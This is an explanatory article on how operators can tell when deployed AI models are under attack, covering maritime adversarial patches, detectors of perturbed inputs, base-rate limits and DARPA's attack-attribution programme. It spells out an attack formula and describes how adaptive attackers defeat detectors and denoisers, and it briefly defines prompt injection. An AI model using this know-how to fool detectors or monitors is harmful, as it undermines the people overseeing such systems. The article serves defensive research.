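# Knowing when an AI model is under attack: situation awareness in high-stakes deployments

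## What it means to know that a model is under attack

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening around a system, what it means and what is likely to follow. Researchers developed the idea for pilots and others who run fast-moving systems, and security researchers later carried it over to computer networks. It now has a use for people who run AI models in ships, hospitals, weapons and large online services, because outsiders can attack the model itself: they can feed it images or text that make it err, or copy it by way of its own answers. The people in charge may then need to know that this is going on, how the attacker did it, to what end, and what to expect next. (AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. That is a separate subject.)

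The Bauza is an experimental uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates for work with the Royal Navy. A person steers it from a control room ashore over a satellite link, while a computer-vision model marks each object in the forward camera's picture and shows a confidence value beside it. The link sometimes drops, and the vessel then continues its mission unless the model reports a contact, in which case it stops and loiters until the link returns. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, tested attacks on this software. In one test, they digitally added a patch, a computed pattern, to the wheelhouse of a boat pictured in rain and waves. The model had reported the boat with a confidence of 0.57 before the change, but reported nothing afterward. If the vessel had lost its link and had only that picture to rely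 on, it would have continued its mission.

Suppose the link is still up, and the operator ashore sees the mark on the boat disappear from the screen. The cause could be salt on the camera housing or water droplets, both of which weakened detection in the Plymouth trials, or it could be an adversarial patch. The screen would look the same either way, and the operator has to work out the cause before the link fails. The confidence values don't help, because the screen shows none for a boat the model has missed. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) make the wider point in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* that a model's confidence gives little insight into attacks.

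### Endsley's three levels

The study of situation awareness grew mainly out of aviation, according to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, and its standard form comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Her *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) models how people make decisions while a system changes around them. The model has three levels. The first is perception, in which operators take in the relevant elements of their surroundings, and the second is comprehension, in which they work out what those elements mean. The highest is "the projection of their status in the near future", as Endsley is quoted in *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of what influences the response to security incidents. For the operator ashore, perception is noticing that the mark has disappeared while the boat is still there. Comprehension is realising that someone has hidden the boat from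 the model, and projection is seeing that the vessel will keep heading towards the boat once the link drops.

*Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (2021) stresses that the levels are degrees of awareness, not steps in a fixed order. For example, if the harbour office warned in the morning that somebody was trying out patches in the area, the operator would have a forecast before there was anything to notice.

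*A Survey on Threat Situation Awareness Systems* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) restates the levels for computer networks as three questions: what is happening, why is it happening, and what may happen in future. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) matches each level to a kind of record. Perception corresponds to an alert from intrusion-detection software; comprehension, to a causal graph reconstructing the processes, files and network connections that led up to the alert; and projection, to an account of where the attack is heading.

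In one recorded attack on a web server, the intruder opened a remote connection, brought in malicious modules and tried to inject one into the program that handles remote logins. The server then became unstable and dropped off the network. The attack produced two alerts. Reconstructing the events behind the later alert was enough to identify the attack, because malicious modules were already running and communicating with outside machines. The earlier alert traced back only to a short-lived process and a failed outgoing connection, which a healthy server might also produce, so it was recognisable as part of an attack only from the events that followed.

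When Alavizadeh and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, experts still did most of the work above the lower levels by hand, slowly and with errors. Software can now draw such graphs because an operating system records which process opened which file. An image model receives an array of pixels and returns a label, with no comparable record of who created or altered the array. This is probably the largest obstacle to moving the idea from networks to models.

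### Five questions and the decisions they change

Three levels are rather coarse for comparing cases, so five narrower questions work better. Each question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change what the operator does.

1. Is this an attack? Salt on a lens calls for a cloth. A patch calls for a person to take over from the model at once, because the attacker chooses when the next error comes.
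2. What was changed? If someone has altered only what the camera picks up, the operator can switch to radar. If the radar picture is the false one, switching makes matters worse.
3. What does the attacker want? This is the attacker's intent, the outcome they are trying to bring about. Against someone who hides a boat to cause a collision, the operator should stop the vessel. Against someone who hides it to land contraband, the better course may be to keep recording and call the coastguard.
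4. Who is it? Attribution can lead to a toolchain, meaning the algorithm, settings and software behind the attack, and a defender can use that to recognise the next attack from the same kit. It can also lead to a person or an organisation, and then an online service can block an account or a state can bring charges.
5. What comes next? A lone prank needs no follow-up. The opening move of a campaign, in which the same actor makes many related attempts over time, is a reason to warn other operators and to keep people on watch.

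Roughly, the first two questions belong to perception, the next two to comprehension and the last to projection. In network research, Alavizadeh and colleagues instead count the source of an attack as part of perception. This makes sense for network traffic, which comes with an address whose region and reputation software can look up, but a patch on a wheelhouse carries no such information about its source.

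### How attackers reach a deployed model

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts the known attacks on AI systems into eleven types. Three of these, along with the older method of sending false signals to sensors, matter most for models already in use.

The best-studied type, which specialists call evasion, works by altering the input. The attacker makes a change, or perturbation, so that the model errs, and the input that carries the change is an adversarial example. One standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method, fits on a line:

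X′ = X − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, X, y_target))

Here X is the original image, θ is the model's weights, y_target is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and J measures how far the model's answer is from y_target. The gradient of J gives the direction of change in each pixel that would increase this distance, and the attacker shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the opposite direction. Walter and colleagues perturbed the camera image and lowered the Bauza model's confidence in a boat detection from 0.82 to below 0.3, the threshold under which the software reports nothing. They thought this version unlikely at sea, since the attacker would have to rewrite the camera feed in real time, and anyone with that much access could take over the vessel's control computer by simpler means. They rated a printed patch, which needs no access to the vessel, among the most likely attacks.

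False sensor signals corrupt a model's input without changing the model itself. Ships broadcast their name, type and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), and a sender can transmit false information. Walter and colleagues (2025) found that well-placed false AIS messages, combined with the radar and camera returns of a small object such as a buoy, could fool a basic system that merged several sensors. The model may then read its data correctly and still be wrong about what is at sea.

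Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a document or a database entry, so that the model serves someone other than its user. The user is usually a victim who does not know that the instructions exist. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this the indirect form, and also use the term "prompt injection" for harmful commands that users type in themselves, in which case the user is the attacker.

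Extraction is different because it doesn't require the model to make a mistake. The attacker sends the model many queries, collects the answers and uses them to build a copy. Developers do much the same in distillation, when they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one of their own. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that the two differ in intent and permission. Each query may look normal, so a defender has to watch the pattern of queries over time. A stolen copy can also help with later attacks, since the attacker can study it at leisure and test perturbations on it.

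Data poisoning is a separate problem. The attacker tampers with the training examples before the model is deployed, and the remedies are mostly guarding and checking the data.

Defenders put their assumptions about an attacker into a threat model. *SHERLOC* (2026), a study of how to work back from attacks to attackers, uses the field's customary three parts: what the attacker knows about the model, what the attacker can do, and what the attacker aims to achieve. In the formula above, the knowledge is θ or a good enough substitute, the capability is being able to change pixels within a size limit of ε, and the objective is y_target. Anyone who has all three can compute the attack. The defender has to infer them from the attack, and *SHERLOC* points out that more than one attacker may fit. This problem is called non-identifiability. For example, a smuggler who wants to slip past and a saboteur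 who wants to cause a collision could print the same patch.

### Robustness without awareness, and the reverse

A model is robust if its outputs stay correct under attack. Awareness means that someone knows there is an attack. Either can exist without the other.

A certified model can be robust without detecting attacks. Its designers can prove that no perturbation within a set distance of an input will change the model's answer. An attacker could send a thousand such perturbations without changing that answer. Without separate monitoring, the operator would not know about the attempts and would have no reason to expect a larger perturbation the next day.

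In the reverse case, the model is fooled but its operators know that something is wrong. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) digitally added patches to the hulls of uncrewed attack boats and tested them against the kind of models that watch harbours from shore. The patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts. But radar still tracks a boat that the camera model has missed, so a simple check can raise an alarm whenever a radar track has no matching camera detection. Operators can't tell from the alarm alone whether they are under attack, because it also sounds when a camera fails for ordinary reasons. And an attack boat disguised as a fishing boat defeats both the model and the check, since the camera model still reports a vessel where the radar has one.

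### Whether the knowledge is worth having

The case for awareness starts with an old military argument that a defender who understands what an attacker can do can choose countermeasures that fit. *Learning About the Adversary* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2023) begins from the maxim "know thy enemy" and adds that attackers' working habits come from training and are extremely hard to change, so what a defender learns from one attack should still hold for the next. Awareness also matters because robustness has limits. Walter and colleagues observed in 2025 that the usual defences often counter a single type of attack, in many cases only under restricted conditions, and don't provide a way to keep operating after an attack succeeds. An operator who knows what is happening can slow down, switch to another sensor or take the helm. A robust model also protects only its owner. An attacker who fails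 against one ship can try the next, whose crew will have no warning unless someone noticed the first attack and reported it.

The first doubts are about the operators. Endsley herself treated attention and working memory as critical limits on what they can take in. Reifschneider cites an experiment with a simulated camera watch in which two-thirds of the operators missed a conspicuous event inside their own field of attention, and the experienced ones did no better than novices. More alarms, many of them false, will not help with that. Operators also have little time to discuss motive, since a boat at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes.

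Karunasingha and colleagues tested this question with software ranking the alerts instead of human analysts. They gave a program successively richer information about security alerts and measured how near the top of the queue it placed those that belonged to real attacks. Reconstructing causes helped a good deal. On one set of recordings, projection brought the average position of the real attacks from 22.0 to 8.5, but the benefit varied with how far ahead the program looked, and the researchers concluded that richer awareness does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The result supports forecasting less than it may seem to, because the projection consisted of activity recorded after the alert, including 40 minutes of it for the 8.5 result. The test therefore measured the value of waiting and looking again, whereas a true forecast would come sooner and could be wrong.

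Nadeem and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack is easier to model than the attacker, and that defenders cannot model actions they don't detect. Defenders' picture of attackers is therefore skewed towards those they have detected.

Whether an operator needs to know the cause of an error depends largely on whether knowing it would change the response. Suppose the Bauza had radar as well as a camera feeding its software, and a standing rule to stop whenever the two disagreed. The rule would work equally well against salt, a broken camera and a patch, so nobody would need to know which had caused the disagreement. But an attacker who learned of the rule could stop the vessel at will by making the sensors disagree, and then the operator would need to know the cause.

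## A detector that inspects each input

An operator who can't tell a patch from salt on the lens would like software that checks every input and warns of tampering. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, proposed an early version for semi-autonomous systems in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. When an input looked attacked, the system would stop acting on its own, warn a person that somebody might be manipulating it, and ask them to take over. Checking radar against camera also triggers an alarm when a camera merely fails, so an alarm that responded only to tampering would be an improvement.

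### A small network attached to a larger one

An image classifier is a stack of layers. The early layers respond to edges and textures, the later ones to more abstract features, and the last gives a probability for each label. Metzen and colleagues attached a second, much smaller network partway up the stack. It uses the numbers the classifier has computed by that point to estimate the probability that the input is an adversarial example.

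They first trained the classifier on ordinary images. Then they ran an attack on every training image to produce an altered copy of each. Finally, they froze the classifier and trained the small network to tell the originals from the altered copies. Because the classifier stays frozen, its answers don't change, so an operator could add such a detector to a model already in service. The operator would need access to the model's inner layers, though, which a customer who rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

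The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier that labelled 91.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The changes were too slight for a person to notice. Half of the test images were originals and half were altered, so guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained and tested on the same attack scored above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%.

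It is a little surprising that a small network can detect alterations that people can't see. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this works because an attacker who wants to change a label with a tiny alteration has to push the image towards a nearby boundary between two labels, and these pushes are similar enough for a network to learn to recognise them. If so, a detector should catch a new attack only to the extent that it resembles the one the detector was trained on.

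Their tests on unseen attacks mostly fit this. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was 89% accurate on that attack and 61% accurate on one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks tested. Detectors tended to transfer better from stronger attacks to weaker ones than the reverse, although on CIFAR-10 those trained on DeepFool transferred poorly. A detector trained on one very slight attack on the ImageNet photographs did no better than guessing, yet one trained on a heavier version of the same attack scored 78% on the slight one, so the slight attack did leave a detectable trace that training on it had failed to find. The protection such a detector offers therefore depends on which attacks the defender trains it on.

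This detector addresses only one of the five questions, whether an input is an attack. Sometimes the answer isn't enough to decide what to do next. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that someone has altered to mislead a driverless car. The car will drive through the junction if it discards the suspicious image, but if it brakes at every altered sign, it may stop abruptly in traffic at a speed limit sign.

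Their remedy is to attack the image a second time to recover its original label. An attack that changes the image as little as possible leaves it just past the model's decision boundary, so a small change away from the wrong label tends to restore the true one. This is harder when the attacker has moved the image well past the boundary or forced a label to which the model had assigned a very low probability. A person who takes over would usually read the sign correctly, but only if there is time.

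Metzen and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker with full access to it. The detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier got fewer than 30% of images right. Retraining the detector against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%. Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that adaptive attackers, who know of a defence and adjust to it, have since defeated many published detectors.

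### The detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors use more of what goes on inside a model. Metzen and colleagues had found that the best layer for their detector depended on the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) therefore averages evidence from several layers, on the grounds that faint pixel noise shows up mostly in the early layers and patches mostly in the deep ones. Each detector of this kind is fitted to a particular network, so an operator who replaces the model needs a new detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) is an attempt to transfer a detector from one network to another.

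*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) goes further and records which neurons fire for each input and how signals flow between them. The idea comes from the causal graphs that security analysts draw from an operating system's logs. Attacked and ordinary inputs produce different graphs, and the researchers raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average by correcting the suspect neurons in a single layer. This is perhaps the nearest thing to the record that image models have lacked. It shows what the model did with an image, but the operator still doesn't learn who supplied the image.

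Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. *NCCR* (2025) reached about 99% against the fast gradient sign method, but did less well when the attacker made large changes to only a few pixels. *AEGIS* (2026) reached 96.1% against the same method and 88.3% against attacks that distort an image's geometry.

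*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports some of the highest detection figures. The detector works with models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares each image with a fixed set of general descriptions, repeats the comparison after small shifts and blurs, and condenses the results into 43 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the image as adversarial or not. The AUC ranged from 91% to nearly 100% on attacks used in training, and from 90% to 99.8% when the detector was trained on one attack and tested on four others. Against attacks tailored to the detector, it averaged 79% and 84% on two image collections. Each image took about 30 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, five times as long as with the simplest alternative.

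An AUC averages over all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give more useful figures in *Learning to Verify*. They copied the classifier, trained the copy further on attacks meant to fool it, and set it to raise an alarm whenever it assigns a low probability to the original's label. The attacker in their tests knows everything about both networks. The table shows the share of successful attacks that this verifier caught at two false-positive rates (the share of harmless inputs flagged as attacks). The last column gives the best result from four older detectors, each tested against an attacker who knew it equally well.

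| Image collection | Verifier, 1% false positives | Verifier, 5% false positives | Best older detector, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 21.5% | 38.8% | 0.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.8% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 29.0% | 46.9% | 0.2% |

These attacks limited how far any one pixel could change. When the researchers instead limited the total change across the image, the verifier caught fewer than 3% of attacks on the first two collections and 62% on the third, at the 5% setting. So in one of the better 2026 results against a fully informed attacker, the verifier caught somewhat less than half of the attacks of the kind it was trained on. Most attackers will know less, and the higher figures may be more accurate for them.

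### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proved that detecting attacks and classifying inputs robustly are much closer in difficulty than they look. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, whereas a robust classifier has to give the right label regardless.

Take an original image x with the correct label y. A detector in Tramèr's sense is a classifier that may also raise an alarm instead of giving a label. It is robust on x up to a distance e if it labels x itself correctly and if, for every image within e of x, it either answers y or raises an alarm. Now suppose that an attacker changes x by at most e/2 and sends the result, x̂. The following procedure always produces a label:

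1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output the label it gives.
2. If it raises an alarm, search among all images within e/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.

The search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within e/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. It may of course hit on some other image x′ first. But x′ is within e/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within e/2 of x, so x′ can't be further from x than the two distances together:

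d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

Within that distance the detector either labels the input y or raises an alarm. It raised no alarm for x′, so it must have labeled x′ as y. The same reasoning applies if the detector accepts x̂ immediately. The procedure therefore turns a detector that withstands changes of size e into a classifier that withstands changes of size e/2 and never needs to reject an input. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

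Nobody could use this classifier, because of the search. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If e/2 allows every number to move by up to four steps in either direction, there are 9 to the power of 3,072 candidates, a figure with more than 2,900 digits. The detector is itself a neural network, and no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an image that it accepts. (The second attack that Morimoto and colleagues carry out is a cheap relative of this search. It follows the gradient to the nearest change of label and comes without a guarantee.)

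Tramèr argues that the theorem has practical bearing even though its classifier is unusable, because researchers have found no way to make classifiers robust by using more computing time. A shortage of training data seems to hold classifiers back, and the procedure needs no more data than the detector did. A claim to detect attacks of size e should therefore surprise us about as much as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size e/2, a problem with a longer record of failed attempts. Tramèr concedes that this step rests on evidence, not proof, and I think it is the step to question if one doubts the conclusion.

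Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any in existence, and none of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. These claims usually arose because the researchers had tested a few fixed attacks and assumed the result held for all attacks.

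The verifier in *Learning to Verify* passes the same test comfortably. On CIFAR-10 it flags about 6% of clean images and misses 57% of attacks, and the classifier behind it gets 7% of clean images wrong. Adding these error rates, as Tramèr does, leaves a robust accuracy of at least about 30%. That bound is well below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's survey reached at half the distance, so the claim is believable. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a detector for medical scans with unusually high detection rates and asserts the "inability to craft an adaptive attack". If that held for every attack up to some size, it would imply a very robust classifier of medical scans. Until someone has tried hard to break the detector, an undiscovered attack seems the more likely explanation. The test can't be applied to detectors for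 which only an AUC is reported.

The theorem also holds in reverse, so a robust classifier can be turned into a detector that raises an alarm whenever some image within e/2 of the input would get a different label. This is nearly practical with certified models, because a failed proof of robustness can serve as the alarm. Published figures fit the theorem well. One certified classifier guarantees the right label for 39% of CIFAR-10 images under changes of up to 4/255, and one certified detector guarantees either the right label or an alarm for 37% under changes of up to 8/255.

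The proof doesn't cover patches, which Walter and colleagues rated among the most likely attacks at sea. It needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. The size of a patch is normally the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which doesn't satisfy this condition, so whether patches are easier to detect than to withstand is still an open question.

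### Ten attacks in a million inputs

Even a detector that no attacker could evade could raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large online service receives a million inputs a day and ten of them are attacks. The base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks, is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, which is far better than anything in the table above.

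It will catch about 10 attacks a day. It will also mark 1% of the other 999,990 inputs, which comes to about 10,000 false alarms. An operator who opens an alarm at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding an attack. In general, with a base rate b, a catch rate t and a false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, or about 10 false alarms a day. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are true. With the verifier's real figures at its 1% setting, the operator would face the same 10,000 false alarms and catch two or three of the ten attacks.

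Published tests can't show whether a detector is good enough for this. The lowest false-positive rate in the verifier's results is 1%, and the clean test set had 2,000 images. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce a false alarm on a set that size in about one run out of fifty. A run with no false alarms would only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 670, which still allows 1,500 false alarms a day. To demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the usual 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 clean inputs without a false alarm, and those inputs would have to resemble the ones the system receives in use.

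*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies models split between two machines, where the first sends intermediate results to the second. Bursts of ordinary interference on the link changed those results so much that clean inputs overlapped heavily with attacked ones. The detector needed prior knowledge of the noise's behavior to tell them apart, and even then it did worse when the split was deeper in the network. A detector on a vessel with a poor satellite link and salt on its camera may have a much higher false-positive rate than it had in the laboratory.

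Detectors also look better in laboratory tests because attacks make up a larger share of the inputs than they do in real use. Half of the images in Metzen's tests were attacks. Under those conditions, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of attacked images and 90% of clean ones gives nine true alarms for each false one. At the online service, where attacks are much rarer, only about one in 11,000 of its alarms would be true.

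The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are among the inputs the detector inspects. If one input in a hundred were an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs would produce equal numbers of true and false alarms. An operator can raise the share of real alarms without changing the detector by running it only on inputs that are already suspect, or by acting only when an independent check agrees. Otherwise, few people would keep checking the alarms for long. An attacker can also raise the base rate by attacking more often.

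### Watching for a campaign

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), at the security company Symantec, start from this last possibility in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*. They think it is a mistake to try to detect single attacks, which they call "statistically invisible one-offs". They reason that an adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong, but models also get ordinary inputs wrong, and the numbers can't be used to tell which errors somebody intended. They think detectors do well in experiments because all the attacked inputs there are difficult and hardly any of the clean ones are. To support this, they use a simplified mathematical model of a classifier, in which accuracy in normal times fell from 93% to 79% when a second detector overruled the classifier on every input that looked difficult.

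I find this argument persuasive about overruling a model, but less so about detecting attacks. Metzen and colleagues wanted the detector to call in a person. After a false alarm, that person may well confirm the model's answer, so the alarm wastes time but needn't cause an error. Echauz and colleagues also work only with the model's final score, and an inner layer may hold traces of an attack that don't appear in that score.

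Their alternative is to monitor the model's condition, as one would a machine's. The model is itself a detector that sorts files into clean and malicious, and the monitor keeps a running record of the scores it gives to each kind. Normally, files with higher scores are more likely to be malicious. When errors become abnormally frequent, or the model gets worse at separating the two kinds, the monitor signals a campaign. It then recalculates how likely a file is to be malicious at each score, and reverses the model's decisions in the score ranges where most of them have become wrong. Once the campaign subsides, the monitor restores the original decision rule. To save time, the defender can simulate various campaigns beforehand and prepare a correction for each.

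They tested this on handwritten digits and on a deliberately weakened model for a device that scans USB sticks at industrial sites. For the scanner, they appended data to files until the model changed its verdict with high confidence, and added the 1,036 resulting files to 4,000 ordinary ones. The model then got more than a third of all verdicts wrong and separated clean from malicious files about as well as random guessing. The correction restored performance to a usable but lower level.

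Unlike a single alarm, such a record can show roughly how large an attack is and when it began and ended. It can also show which kind of error has increased, which is evidence of what the attacker wants. If more malicious files are getting through while clean ones pass as before, someone is probably trying to get malware in. A sudden rise in blocked clean files would instead suggest an attempt to make the scanner useless. If an attack has been growing for three days, there is some reason to expect it to continue for a fourth.

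The same approach can help when a detector's individual alarms are too unreliable to be useful. If the online service's 10,000 false alarms a day occur independently, the daily total will typically vary by about 100. Ten attacks would be too few to notice against that variation, but 500 would add about 495 alarms, nearly five times the usual variation. The operator could then tell from the total that something unusual was happening, even though only one alarm in twenty was true. In practice, false alarms are not independent. Fog, a new camera or a software update can raise thousands of scores at once, so the operator would still have to work out whether an attacker or something harmless caused the extra alarms.

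More basically, the method of Echauz and colleagues requires somebody to find out the correct answers. A malware scanner may get them in a fraction of a second if a cloud service can look the file up, but they can take up to several days on a machine without a network connection. At sea they may never arrive, because nobody goes back to check what every shape in the camera picture was. A monitor can work without the correct answers by counting the scores close to the borderline, where many attacks on images end up. That count would have missed the attack on the scanner, because all of the altered files had scores far from the borderline.

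## DARPA's programme to reconstruct attack methods from altered inputs

A detector can flag an altered image without showing how somebody altered it. In July 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), a programme to work out the method from the image itself. SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), a copy of the official notice, explains that defenders often don't know which tools or people are behind an attack, and that recovering the tools "may aid in identifying an adversary". In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, a study RED funded, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) expected such techniques to give operators "adversarial situation awareness" in high-stakes applications.

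### What DARPA asked for

RED covered forged media that deceive people as well as inputs that deceive models. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* gives DARPA's example of an intelligence analyst reviewing a video in which someone has changed a person's identity to misdirect blame. The software would isolate the altered material and check whether it resembled the output of known forgery tools. This might show whether the forger had used a public tool, modified one or written a new one.

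The first phase was to produce algorithms that identify toolchains automatically. In the second, teams would build large searchable databases of toolchains for use in attribution and defence. A match in such a database could link two attacks before anyone had identified the attacker. Military & Aerospace Electronics listed longer-term goals, including learning a toolchain's signature from only a few attacks and sorting attacks into families without knowing the tools in advance.

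RED probably had a modest budget and a short schedule. Its call came under DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019). In another call under the same announcement, DARPA allowed nine months for each of two phases. For a third call, Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts Gamebreaker AIE* gives a ceiling of $1 million per award. The scheme's general rules also let DARPA fund only the first phase.

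RED led to several published experiments, but it is less clear whether the database was completed. In May 2022, DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's testing office, still described the database as an aim. DARPA's *RED*, the agency's programme page, describes the programme's aims but gives no results.

### From an altered image to a perturbation

An altered image x′ is the sum of the original image x and the perturbation δ:

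x′ = x + δ

A defender who had both images could subtract the original from the altered one to get δ, and different attack methods leave different patterns in it. With the fast gradient sign method, δ consists almost entirely of two numbers, ε and −ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time and trimming any change that exceeds ε in size. Some of these steps cancel out, so δ has a spread of values between −ε and ε.

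Usually the defender has only x′, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Estimate the original image and subtract it from x′. The remainder is an estimate of δ.
2. Compute features from the estimate that make the traces of an attack easier to see.
3. Give these features to a classifier that has learned from attacks of known origin, and have it name the method and its settings.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much the first step matters. They attacked photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using five methods: the fast gradient sign method, two versions of PGD, a patch, and the Square attack, which tries random changes and checks the model's answers. They ran every method except the patch at four strengths, giving 17 classes of attack. They then trained a standard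 image network on about 124,000 successful attacks and tested it on about 52,000 others.

The network classified 99.4% of cases correctly when it received the true perturbation. When it received only the altered image, it averaged 54.8%, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

Ordinary JPEG compression recovered most of the accuracy lost when the original image is missing. JPEG discards fine detail, including much of a faint perturbation, so the compressed picture can substitute for the original. Subtracting it from the altered image leaves a "fingerprint", a mixture of the perturbation and fine detail from the photograph. The network classified these fingerprints with 85.05% accuracy. Compressed sensing, which rebuilds a picture from a random sample of its pixels, produced fingerprints that were hardly more useful than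 the altered image.

The network mostly made mistakes on weak attacks. When the researchers added four smaller strengths for one version of PGD, accuracy on JPEG fingerprints fell to 72.1%, while accuracy on true perturbations stayed at 97.2%. In practice, an attacker can choose any strength, including one between two of the defender's classes. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest estimating strength as a continuous quantity.

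Gong and colleagues trained a neural network to remove the perturbation. Their first version learned from pairs of original and attacked ImageNet photographs to match each original as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. But the model under attack gave the restored photograph the same label as the original in only 42.8% of cases, because even a small remnant of a perturbation can mislead a model.

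They therefore added two conditions to the training. The cleaned picture had to receive the original's label, and the estimated perturbation, when added to the original, had to produce the same wrong label as the real attack. The new version met the first condition in 85.7% of test cases and the second in 80.4%, although its cleaned pictures were slightly further from the originals in their pixel values. On AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks not used in training, it met the two conditions in 94.6% and 88.4% of cases, respectively.

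The two figures fell sharply, to 36.3% and 57.1%, when the attacker knew about the denoiser and designed the perturbation to survive it. An operator could still use the denoiser after an attack by someone unaware of it, but couldn't assume that the estimated perturbation was right if the attacker might have a copy of the denoiser.

### From a perturbation to a method and its settings

In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) worked from the altered image without estimating the original. They used two features borrowed from image forensics, chosen because the photograph itself would be less prominent in them.

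The first, the Laplacian residual, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours by adding up the neighbours' values and subtracting eight times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where the colour is even and large where a pixel stands out, so the filter removes smooth parts of the photograph and leaves pixel-level noise.

The second feature is a table of co-occurrences. For each pair of brightness values i and j, it records how often a pixel of value i sits directly beside one of value j:

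C(i, j) = number of adjacent pairs with values i and j

Goebel and colleagues tabulated how often each pair of values occurs in neighbouring pixels. They made one table for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs in each of the three colour channels, and gave all six to a neural network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so most of the counts lie near each table's diagonal. An attack adds noise, which spreads the counts outwards.

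The researchers used ImageNet photographs and attacked two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with the fast gradient sign method and PGD at several settings. This gave 12 classes of attack and one of untouched images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes in each task.

| Task | Unprocessed image | Laplacian residual | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched or attacked | 92.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
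| Untouched, fast gradient sign or PGD | 91.9% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| Untouched, attack on ResNet50 or attack on VGG16 | 92.5% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
| All 13 classes | 92.8% | 76.6% | 83.5% |

Both features made it easier to identify the method but harder to identify the model under attack. With co-occurrences, the network mistook three-quarters of the weakest fast gradient attacks on VGG16 for the same attack on ResNet50. The tables seem to preserve how much noise an attack adds but not where in the picture the noise goes, which depends on the model. An operator who wants to know both the method and the model would do better to run two classifiers on different features.

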